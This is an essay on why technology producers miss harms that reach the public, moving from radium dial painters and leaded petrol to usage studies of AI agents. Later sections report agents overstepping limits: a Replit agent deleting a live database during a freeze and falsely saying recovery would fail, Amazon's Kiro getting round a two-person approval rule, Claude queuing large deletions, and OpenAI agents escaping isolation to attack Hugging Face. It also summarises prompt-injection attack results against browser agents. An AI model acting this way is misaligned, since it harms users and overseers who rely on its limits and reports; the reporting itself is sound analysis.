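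Few people knew more about radium than Marie Curie or had worked with it longer, yet in 1928 she told reporters that she had never heard of anything like the dial painters' illness, even during the war, when countless factories handled radium. Physics Today's *Marie Curie and the perils in radium* confirms that French workers applied the paint with small cotton-tipped sticks, which they had no need to lick. Curie had already campaigned for lead screens and regular blood tests in the radium industry, but neither would have stopped workers from swallowing paint. After reading how the Americans painted, she said it was imperative to change the method.

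The two groups were less separate at the Orange factory. Von Sochocky, the inventor of the paint, had so much radium in and on his body that he disturbed the instruments he used to measure radium. Sharpe reports that while helping Martland test the painters' breath, von Sochocky discovered that his own was more radioactive than theirs. He also had chronic radiation damage to the skin of his fingers.

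Time's *Death of Radium Painter* attributes von Sochocky's illness to radioactive dust and gas, so he had taken in radium as the painters had, but by a different route. The magazine also claims that he lived for eight years after learning what was wrong with him, which would mean he knew by about 1920. Sharpe and Coursey date Martland's diagnosis to 1925, which is more plausible because Martland examined von Sochocky that year with tests the two of them had only just devised.

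The death of the chemist Edwin Leman in June 1925 helped expose the danger to the dial painters. Martland suspected radium and asked von Sochocky to help with the autopsy. They found about 14 micrograms of radioactive material in Leman's body, most of it mesothorium. According to Coursey, von Sochocky then suggested that they look at some sick dial painters, and within days they were examining two sisters, Marguerite Carlough and Sarah Maillefer. Coursey regards Leman's case as the first to bring focused attention to radium poisoning. Frederick Hoffman had described the painters' illness the month before, so Martland might have reached them anyway. Still, a producer's injury can lead investigators to the people outside the laboratory, though in this case it did so about three years after the first known death of a painter.

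### Lead in petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that adding tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, to petrol stopped engines from knocking. By early 1923, about a year later, he had lead poisoning and had to take time off to recover. In October 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Although he had been poisoned himself, Midgley then washed his hands in the liquid and breathed its vapour in front of reporters to try to show that it was safe.

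These injuries came from concentrated tetraethyl lead, which people can absorb through their lungs and skin. Drivers bought it heavily diluted in petrol. The public was exposed mainly to lead from exhaust, which people breathed in and which settled in dust and soil. Young children swallowed some of it when they put their hands in their mouths. They took in small amounts over several years, while their brains were still developing, and most had no symptoms that a parent or doctor would notice. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Researchers can detect such a difference only by comparing many children.

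The early deaths led to precautions in the factories, and some officials considered the matter largely settled. In December 1928 James Leake of the Public Health Service spoke at a conference on radium, and Kovarik and Neuzil quote him comparing it with the work on tetraethyl lead: "The martyrdom of a few may save many." Americans could still buy leaded petrol for ordinary cars more than sixty years later. Midgley's poisoning had shown that a large dose of the additive could make an adult ill in months, but it gave almost no information about what a small dose of lead would do to a child over years.

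Ignorance explains only part of that delay. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust from leaded petrol could slowly poison the public. The companies that sold it had heard this warning and had a lot of money at stake. If they had taken it seriously, they could have measured lead in children long before Needleman did.

### What U.S. Radium knew and when

The premise that producers judge safety from their own use has the weakest support. Some sellers of radium tonics did so openly. At U.S. Radium, the chemist Leman had lesions on his hands but scoffed at Drinker's warning. Drinker thought this was typical of the people in charge, who he said showed an "utter lack of realization of the dangers" of radium. Leman probably meant what he said, since he would have had good reason to use tongs if he had expected radium to kill him. But Drinker did not establish where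 the managers' attitude came from. They may have relied on their own health, on doctors who prescribed radium, or on what suited the business.

A rival explanation is that the company knew enough about radium to protect its chemists but left the painters unprotected because protection cost money and the women had no means of demanding it. If so, exposure patterns are almost irrelevant. Kovarik and Neuzil take roughly this view and describe the painters as expendable, like many other factory workers of the period. They report that the painters' lawyer, Raymond Berry, charged that the company had "in no way screened, protected or warned" them.

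The factory's costs and wages fit this explanation. Radium cost about $100,000 a gram when gold cost 66 cents, so wiping brushes on a cloth or rinsing them in water wasted expensive paint, whereas the company did not have to pay for what a woman swallowed. Painters were paid by the dial, usually $1.44 for 24 according to Sharpe, so those who took longer to shape their brushes earned less. Jobs were scarce for women with little training, and these paid well.

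The law also made it hard for the painters to get compensation. New Jersey compensated workers only for occupational diseases that its statute named. Phosphorus poisoning was on the list, so after a doctor reported it in a painter in 1922, officials searched the plants for phosphorus, found none and recorded no violation. When Grace Fryer decided to sue over radium, she needed two years to find a lawyer. By then, her suit could proceed only if the court counted the state's two-year limit from the date she learned the cause of her illness. She and four other women each asked for $250,000. In 1928, too ill to wait for a trial, they each settled for $10,000, $600 a year for life, and medical and legal expenses.

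The strongest evidence is the company's response to Drinker's report of June 1924, which recommended changes to protect the workers. The president, Arthur Roeder, disputed the findings and cited an internal report that he would not let Drinker read, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013). The company also sent the state's labour department a version of Drinker's report altered to say that "every girl is in perfect condition". Drinker learned of this in 1925 from Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, and published the original despite the threat of a lawsuit.

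The lawsuits against the company might explain why it wanted to delay publication, but not why it altered the report. After the labour commissioner saw Drinker's original report, he ordered U.S. Radium to adopt all the recommendations. The Harvard account links the factory's closure to this order, while Sharpe also mentions falling demand, bad publicity and lawsuits.

The company was no more open when the women sued. Fryer let Flinn examine her, and he told her that her health was as good as his own. A colleague who was present agreed. She later discovered that Flinn was a paid consultant to U.S. Radium with no licence to practise medicine, and that his colleague was a vice president of the company. In April 1928 the company's experts measured the five women and found no radioactivity. Tests for the women's side that month found it in the breath of all five, and in November a physicist brought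 in by the company to try again found the same.

The owners' lack of personal experience with lip-pointing is a poor explanation for what they did from June 1924, because by then they had a detailed warning from an expert they had chosen themselves. The earlier years are less clear. The company's list of references on radium's dangers shows that someone there had read about injuries. But, as Coursey notes, in 1914 the American Medical Association approved radium solutions for doctors to inject or give by mouth, and it did not withdraw its approval until 1932. An owner who trusted doctors had some reason to think swallowing a little radium was harmless. Von Sochocky's remark to a painter in 1918, if she remembered it correctly, suggests he was not so sure. A more cautious employer would have protected the women without waiting to learn which route of exposure was worst.

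The distinction matters because the two failures harmed somewhat different people in different ways. Fryer stopped painting in 1920, so no response to a report in 1924 could have kept radium out of her bones. The owners' failure to recognise or investigate the danger was responsible for her illness, and their later refusal to admit the danger took money and time she did not have. For a woman still pointing her brush in 1924, concealment could add to the dose. It could also keep the warning from painters at other companies.

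Producers can also remain ignorant of a harm because the people it injures lack power. The dentist who treated Amelia Maggia asked the company for the formula of its paint, and the company refused. When the physicist Elizabeth Hughes testified that the five women's breath was radioactive, the company's lawyer had her admit that she was a housewife with small children who had not worked in a laboratory for five years. The painters had experience the chemists lacked, but few ways to make anyone in authority learn from it. An owner who can dismiss complaints can easily remain ignorant, and he may then be sincere when he says he sees no danger.

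Producers who share an exposure also have more reason to do something about it. In 1941 nine men on an advisory committee set the first limit for radium in the body, 0.1 micrograms. They agreed to choose a level they would be perfectly comfortable with if the workers were their own wives and daughters, although Coursey notes that the published guidance left out this criterion. The committee already had the scientific evidence, but imagining their families in the workroom helped them decide how much risk to accept.

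### Why famous cases give no rate

The radium, thalidomide and Therac-25 cases are famous because they were terrible and because the victims had trusted people who should have known better. They show how a harm can miss a technology's producers, but not how often this happens. Anyone who searches history for inventors who escaped a harm will find some, whether this happened with 1 percent of dangerous technologies or 90 percent.

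In November 1924, the New York World's list of 140 dead scientists could have led readers to the opposite conclusion, that X-rays and radium were most dangerous to the experts. But the list is not a fair comparison with the painters either, because the newspaper was also choosing cases and wanted martyrs. Its total covered many years and two technologies, and many of the dead were probably doctors who used the equipment but had not invented it.

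Even within a single technology, the best-known victims are unusual. In his history for Argonne National Laboratory, Rowland reports that many people who came to the laboratory's researchers after working with radium or living near a contaminated site had no detectable radium in their bodies. He concludes that radium inside the body had seriously harmed only dial workers, patients, people who dosed themselves and a few chemists. Kovarik and Neuzil's article and the popular books naturally concentrate on women who were dying.

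Cases in which producers' own experience revealed the harm are the most likely to be missing from the historical record. If a chemist tries a new sedative, becomes ill and throws the rest away, the company never sells it and no historian writes about it. Nor does anyone write about a fault that a programmer notices on her own computer and quickly fixes. To estimate how often producers miss the worst harm, researchers would need a list of products chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each product, they would then have to record who suffered the worst harm and whether the producers could have encountered it in their own use.

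The study of factory machines comes closer to this than the famous disasters do, because von Hippel and Tyre counted every problem that met their criteria, however dull. But they counted only problems that remained after the machines reached the factory. Nobody recorded how many faults the developers had found and fixed in the laboratory, so the 22 surprises could be most of the machines' faults or a small fraction of them.

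## How AI company staff and the public use agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have published studies of how people use their AI agents. These studies give some idea of how the exposure of AI company staff differs from everyone else's, although only OpenAI's compares the two groups in detail. The companies took the usage figures from their own records and chose what to publish. Outsiders can't easily check the numbers because the records contain customers' private messages.

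### OpenAI's staff and its customers

Codex is OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. It opens files, runs commands and changes documents on its user's behalf, whereas people mostly use ChatGPT for conversation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of Codex users: individuals with personal accounts, free or paid; organisational users with business accounts, usually through an employer; and OpenAI's own workers. All six authors were working for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from universities. They used automated classifiers to sort requests without reading them.

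The table gives some of their results for the weeks before 11 June 2026. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and output tokens are the ones an AI system generates. A "skill" is a reusable set of instructions for a task.

| Measure | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
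| Codex's share of output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Less than 1 percent of individual users used Codex, but they generated 16.5 percent of that group's output tokens through it. The average Codex user must have generated at least 20 times as much text there as the average individual user generated in ChatGPT. This ratio exaggerates how much work people give to agents, because an agent generates code, commands and reasoning, while a chatbot may answer in a paragraph.

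OpenAI also offers an agent through ChatGPT, which can browse the web and run code. In the week before 11 June, ChatGPT used at least one outside tool in 21.9 percent of turns (a turn is one request and everything the system does in response), compared with 60.3 percent for Codex. So probably more than 1 percent of individual users relied on some kind of agent.

All three groups used Codex mainly for software work, though they also asked it to explain existing programs, test changes and set up computers. OpenAI's workers used it more for research and business functions, while organisational users concentrated more on programming. The individual users were not a cross-section of the public. Judging by their requests, about three-fifths were software developers, and fewer than one in ten used it mainly for private matters such as hobbies, household tasks or their own finances.

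Many of OpenAI's workers are not engineers, and their use of Codex grew quickly. In January 2026 the legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their output through Codex. The share rose to about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent within another month. Among legal workers at OpenAI's customers, the average was still only 1.9 percent. OpenAI's lawyers could attend training sessions and learn from colleagues, and the company sets no limit on how much its staff use AI.

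Johnston and colleagues estimated the length of tasks only for a small sample of individual users who had let OpenAI train its models on their data. An AI model judged how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. The share of these users who gave Codex at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4 percent in December 2025 to 70.2 percent in May 2026. The share who gave it a task of eight hours or more rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. Without the same estimate for OpenAI's workers, we can't tell whether they set longer tasks than the public.

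But the study does show that OpenAI's workers ran their agents for longer than users outside the company. On 11 June the median OpenAI worker ran Codex for a total of 2.5 hours. For workers at the 99th percentile, the daily total had recently reached about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running day and night. Totals outside the company were substantially lower, and the median outside user ran Codex only occasionally. OpenAI's workers also ran more agents at once, and 28.6 percent of them had five or more running simultaneously at some point in the week. These comparisons cover only people who already used Codex, so they leave out more than 99 percent of individual users.

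### Approving and interrupting Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, its standard settings required users to approve each action, such as changing a file or running a command, unless they turned on auto-approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

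Anthropic's researchers conclude that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible for programmers, who can read the agent's code while it works. But experienced users may also have been doing harder work, which needs more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Few members of the public will ever have 750 sessions of practice with an agent. A programmer who starts three sessions every working day reaches that number in about a year, but someone who uses an agent four times a year, to plan holidays, would need almost 190 years.

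Anthropic reports that its own staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We can't compare this with the customer figures, because Anthropic counted staff interventions per session and customer interruptions per turn, and a session can contain many turns.

The researchers also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as searching a database or sending an email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 125 calls a day would do something irreversible about once a day on average. Claude itself classified the calls and could not always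 distinguish real actions from tests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions in June 2026 started with the permission checks switched off. When Claude Code did ask about a single action, users approved it 97 percent of the time. They were more careful with larger decisions and rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed.

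In August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the user approves individual actions only if the agent gets stuck. Anthropic's staff have the same default, but they may be better than customers at noticing when the checking program makes a mistake.

### What people do with a browser agent

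Programming makes up a much smaller share of what people ask a general-purpose browser agent to do. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from its launch in July 2025 until late October. They randomly sampled 100,000 of the agent's users and classified all their queries in which it controlled the browser or acted in a connected program, such as a calendar. All but one of the authors worked for Perplexity.

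Personal use made up 55 percent of these queries, work 30 percent and education 16 percent. The largest topic, at 36 percent, was "productivity", which included editing documents, managing email and changing account settings. Learning and research accounted for 21 percent, media and entertainment for 16 percent, and shopping for 10 percent. Travel and job-hunting together made up roughly 14 percent.

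The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9.4 percent of queries. The agent visited an email service in about 11 percent of queries and Amazon in 3.5 percent, but GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in only 1.9 percent. Most people who shopped with the agent used it to search for products or summarise information about them. Buying was not among the ten most common tasks, so in many of these cases the user could still reject a poor suggestion before spending any money.

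The sample was not typical of the public. Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts and note that the sample consisted mainly of early adopters. People in digital technology jobs made up 28 percent of the agent's users. Perplexity first gave access to subscribers to its top plan, at $200 a month, and to selected people from a waiting list. This group made nine times as many agent queries per person as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone.

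Technology workers used the browser agent for much the same things as other people. Shopping made up 9.3 percent of their queries, close to the overall figure, and travel made up 6 percent. AI company staff presumably shop and book holidays with agents too, so they could run into some of the same problems as the public. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff figures cover use at work, so they do not show how often this happens.

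These shares may also have changed since 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures adoption from agent configurations on GitHub, not from a company's usage logs. It finds that better-paid occupations adopted agents more, but that occupations requiring at least a master's degree adopted them less than those requiring a bachelor's. Such data would probably not include a hotel manager who books through a browser agent, because most people use GitHub to work on software.

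OpenAI mainly counts tokens, Anthropic counts tool calls and sessions, and Perplexity counts queries. These differences make it hard to combine all these shares into one operational profile for staff and another for the public, and then compare the risks as with the ladders. For example, if people give an agent 10 programming jobs that take 50 tool calls each and 50 shopping jobs that take 10 each, programming makes up half of the tool calls but only a sixth of the jobs. This could explain some of the difference between Anthropic's figure for software and Perplexity's, but probably not all of it, since the two companies also sell different products to different people.

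### How exposure differs

The next table compares typical conditions for staff at work with those for the public. It is based on the usage studies and some inference, and many people don't fit the pattern. For example, a programmer at a bank may use an agent almost exactly as an engineer at an AI company does.

| Condition | AI company staff at work | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Software, research and office work | Email, study, shopping, entertainment and travel, as well as programming |
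| Ability to check the result | Can often test it or ask an expert colleague | Depends on the user's own knowledge of the subject |
| Permissions | Often broad, with automatic checks | Vary by product and by the user's choices |
| Model tier | The newest models, some before release, with no usage limit at OpenAI | Free and paid plans with different levels of access |
| Technical support | Training, and colleagues who build the product | Help pages, customer support or an employer's IT staff |
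| Stakes | The company's code, data and computers | The user's own money, accounts, grades and messages, or an employer's |
| Language | Probably mostly English | Any language |

The ability to check results may matter most, because it determines whether a mistake remains in the finished work. Software is unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic's February study points out that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A patient who asks an agent to compare two insurance policies would have to read both to check its answer.

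Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions suggests how much expertise helps. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session succeeded. Users rated as novices achieved verified success, meaning success with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

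These figures somewhat overstate the effect of expertise, because Claude rated users as more expert partly for asking it to verify the right things. Someone who asks for tests is therefore more likely both to be rated an expert and to have passing tests as evidence of success. But novices also did worse on a looser measure, achieving at least partial success in 77 percent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 percent for the more knowledgeable users.

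Users benefited from knowing the subject, not from knowing how to program. People in software jobs had verified success in about 30 percent of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26 percent. An accountant can therefore be better able than an AI company's engineer to check an agent's bookkeeping. Members of the public are at a disadvantage mainly when they turn to an agent because they don't know the subject, as a first-time home buyer might when asking about a mortgage.

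Experienced programmers tend to give their agents more freedom than beginners do, but some consumer products give the agent a lot of freedom from the start, whoever is using it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' technical and safety features, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet, once started, did not. A Comet user could therefore have less control over individual steps than a programmer using Claude Code's original settings, without having chosen this.

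Model tier also changes exposure. Perplexity sold its Pro plan for $20 a month and its Max plan for $200, and Comet did not reach free users until almost three months after launch. On products that reserve their best models for paying customers, people on free plans depend on a weaker agent than the one staff use every day, and engineers testing unreleased models may not remember which mistakes the free one makes.

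People outside these companies may also misunderstand what an agent can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) gave 31 people representative tasks on two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but had significant difficulties, partly because the agents' abilities did not match what they expected. A new employee at OpenAI could ask a colleague what the agent can do. However, the study is small, and companies have changed their agents a lot since 2025.

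There is less evidence about language than about any other condition. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that most research on agent use covers American platforms, with little on Chinese or other ones. The American platforms also have more users in richer countries. In the Perplexity study, agent users per million people correlated strongly with national income per person (r = 0.85 on logarithmic scales). A company whose staff work in English and whose most active customers live in rich countries could easily miss a fault that affects people who write to their agents in Bengali.

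AI company staff sometimes have more at stake than the public. In one internal case that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. This could have cost Anthropic far more than a wrong flight would cost a traveller. But a large company can absorb the loss and has engineers who can repair the damage, while the traveller has to pay for the flight personally.

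### Failures that staff meet first

Staff use agents so heavily that they will also meet some failures long before the public does. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file once in every 10,000 hours of running. A person who runs one for an hour a week would wait about 190 years on average to see this. One of OpenAI's heaviest users, with 71 hours of agent time a day, would see it in less than five months.

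Staff also encounter failures that depend on access the public doesn't have. Anthropic's other two internal examples are at least partly of this kind. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full administrative control. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked the actions in all three cases. Staff can therefore learn about a failure without suffering the harm, provided that someone records what the safeguard blocked.

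The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, even though they were supposed to be isolated. An ordinary customer could hardly have discovered this failure. In the week that Johnston and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time.

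OpenAI's agents failed in the company's own testing, in an attack that took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident, published in August. The first people harmed were outside the company, which shows that a producer's testing can endanger others. Still, OpenAI learned of the failure from an evaluation rather than a customer's complaint, and Axios reported in August that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks.

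Some of the staff's experience should help the public later. Johnston and colleagues find that organisations outside OpenAI now use Codex much as OpenAI's own staff did in the second half of 2025. If customers go on to run many agents at once, OpenAI will have had most of a year to find the problems this causes, a useful head start for a company's programmers.

It is less useful to people whose use is not changing in the same way. A student who asks a browser agent for help with an exercise is not on the way to becoming an engineer with five agents, and in three years may have the same needs and the same difficulty checking the answer. Auto mode will be an early test of how well safeguards transfer between different kinds of users. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, which extends it well beyond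 programming. Anthropic had used its findings to strengthen the checks across all its products, but the safety figures it published with the change covered only Claude Code.

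## Agent failures that staff rarely meet in their own use

Some agent failures depend on conditions that are common among the public but unusual among AI company staff, such as being unable to read the code an agent writes. An engineer at an AI company can read a program's code before she uses it, but a shop owner may be able to tell only whether the program runs.

Staff will never encounter a failure in their own use if none of them can be in the condition that causes it. If some of them can be in that condition but seldom are, they will encounter the failure rarely. If the public is in that condition first, staff will encounter the failure later than the public does. A company can also find failures outside its staff's own use by deliberately looking for them.

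### Software that its owner cannot check

In "vibe coding", a user describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes nearly all of the code. Lovable, a company that sells such an agent, reported more than eight million users in early 2026 and over 100,000 new applications a day. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined how secure this software is in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable's agent had written at least 90 percent of the code. They then chose 200 at random from the web applications that anyone could visit.

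AI auditors searched the code for flaws, and two of the researchers then checked each one by hand and kept those that an attacker could exploit. They confirmed 1,186 flaws across 182 of the 200 applications. About two-thirds were of high or critical severity. In one application, the agent had left itself a note to add a password check to the log-in page but never added it, so anyone could log in as another user with just that person's email address. In another, the agent saved copies of the database and relied on the user to keep them private. The user published them on GitHub, exposing people's names and email addresses.

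Neither mistake stops an application from working. In a benchmark of real programming tasks, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in over 70 percent of the agent-written code that did what the task required. Someone who judges software by trying it out will probably be satisfied with code like this.

People without programming skill often have few ways to judge code that an AI system writes for them. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who code with AI, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality. But the only respondents who reported never checking the code before use were non-developers, while about 45 percent of professionals said they always checked it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites one user who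 copied 31 error messages in a row back to the AI system without trying to understand them.

Deng and colleagues did not sort the applications by their builders' skill or compare them with software written by people. Some of the 200 builders may have been professionals working quickly, so the study does not show how much of the danger comes from inexperience.

Expertise can make an agent's first draft worse. For 70 of the flaws, Deng and colleagues restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, three times under each of eight conditions. The flaw returned in 25.7 percent of runs after a short request such as a non-expert might write, and in 45.7 percent after a detailed technical request, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate to 11 percent.

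Engineers at AI companies will therefore see plenty of insecure code, but they can read it and will rarely publish it without doing so. Other employees, including the lawyers and recruiters who now use Codex at OpenAI, are closer to the shop owner's position, although they can ask a colleague to check the code. If nobody checks it, they may publish insecure code without finding out.

### Replit's deleted database

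In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, but Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin could see that the data had gone, but he did not at first detect the agent's false statement that Replit's recovery function would not work in this case. He later restored the data himself. He told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's account. According to NDTV, he also claimed that the agent had covered up bugs by inventing data and reports.

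Fortune calls Lemkin a software engineer, so he is not a good example of an unskilled user. But a less confident user might have believed the agent and assumed the data was lost. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund and said the company was starting to separate live databases from development databases automatically. Professional teams commonly do this already, so Replit's own engineers could have used the agent for a long time without giving it a live database to delete.

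However, staff will meet destructive actions by agents about as soon as anyone, and experienced engineers do not always escape them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a 2025 incident at Amazon in which the company's own agent, Kiro, was supposed to fix a bug. It used an engineer's unusually broad access, got around a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Agents at Anthropic have also attempted large deletions.

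Wang and colleagues classified 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent worked mostly alone. The two settings differed in what the person could see, stop or undo. The databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they are a poor guide to errors that users cannot detect.

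### Prompt injection in personal accounts

Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. It is particularly dangerous in a browser agent, which reads pages written by strangers with access to its user's email, shopping and bank accounts. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that the median site among the thousand most popular includes content from 66 outside parties, such as advertisers. It also cites tests in which instructions hidden in Reddit posts led agents to leak one-time log-in codes and credit card numbers.

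Agents can also fall for ordinary scams. When researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's browser, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site, it sometimes entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports how often attacks succeeded against browser agents that people use. The researchers set up a page of product reviews containing an attack and asked each agent 20 times to recommend a product. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's product every time, Comet 12 times and OpenAI's Codex browser 4 times. A better-known kind of attack worked 4 times on Edge and never on the other two, though zero successes in 20 trials is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent. A bad recommendation is much less serious than a stolen card number, and an agent that recommends the attacker's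 product may still refuse to hand over card details.

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI models that agents run on, using 1,024 browsing tasks. It first used fixed attacks, then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack each time based on what the model did. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against six of the models. The last column covers only attacks meant to change something in an account or application, not those meant to alter the agent's answer.

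| Model | Fixed attack | Revised attacks | Revised attacks meant to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

These figures do not measure a customer's chance of losing money, because finished products add safeguards around the model and a real attacker may not get to watch the agent's response and try again 63 times. But testing with the fixed attacks alone would have made GPT-5.5 look safer than Sonnet 5, when it was about twice as vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

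Companies have made progress against prompt injection. Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 49.36 percent of test scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 percent with Sonnet 4.6, according to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026). But attackers also change their methods, and Iqbal quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

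Staff who use browser agents could become victims too, but they rarely will, partly because there are so few of them. Suppose one browsing session in 10 million is successfully attacked. A company whose 5,000 employees each have two sessions a day would expect about 0.4 successful attacks a year, with a roughly 70 percent chance of none. Ten million customers who browse just as much would suffer about 730 a year. Staff may also be quicker than most people to distrust a strange page. But an attacker who wanted a company's secrets might target its employees first.

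Companies that test for prompt injection know about it before any employee falls victim. But staff are unlikely to learn from their own browsing how often it happens to customers or which sites it comes from.

### Emotional reliance and reinforced delusion

Some people come to depend on an AI system for company. Others develop delusions that the system appears to confirm over weeks of conversation. Nearly all the evidence about these harms concerns chatbots, not agents.

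The largest prevalence estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group was roughly 560,000 people and the other two were roughly 1.2 million each.

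OpenAI counted users who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. About 5 percent of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so many of these users would have been in distress even without a chatbot. The company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates could change.

Many of the people exposed are minors. In 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Of these, 72 percent had tried an AI companion, a chatbot for personal conversation, and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Regular users are not necessarily dependent on their companions.

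Courts have had little opportunity to decide whether chatbots cause serious harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a verdict. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed that November, some about delusions in adults.

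The main dispute is about cause. In a four-week trial with 981 adults in 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. A delusion could also begin before the conversations and still grow worse because of them, especially if the chatbot flatters its user, as ChatGPT did excessively after an update in April 2025.

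These harms are hard for staff to discover partly because they depend on long use. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of the companion chatbot Replika changed its underlying model and restricted erotic role play in 2023. Many users were reportedly devastated, and one compared the change to a lobotomy. An employee who had tried the new version for a few days would have had no long relationship with the chatbot to lose.

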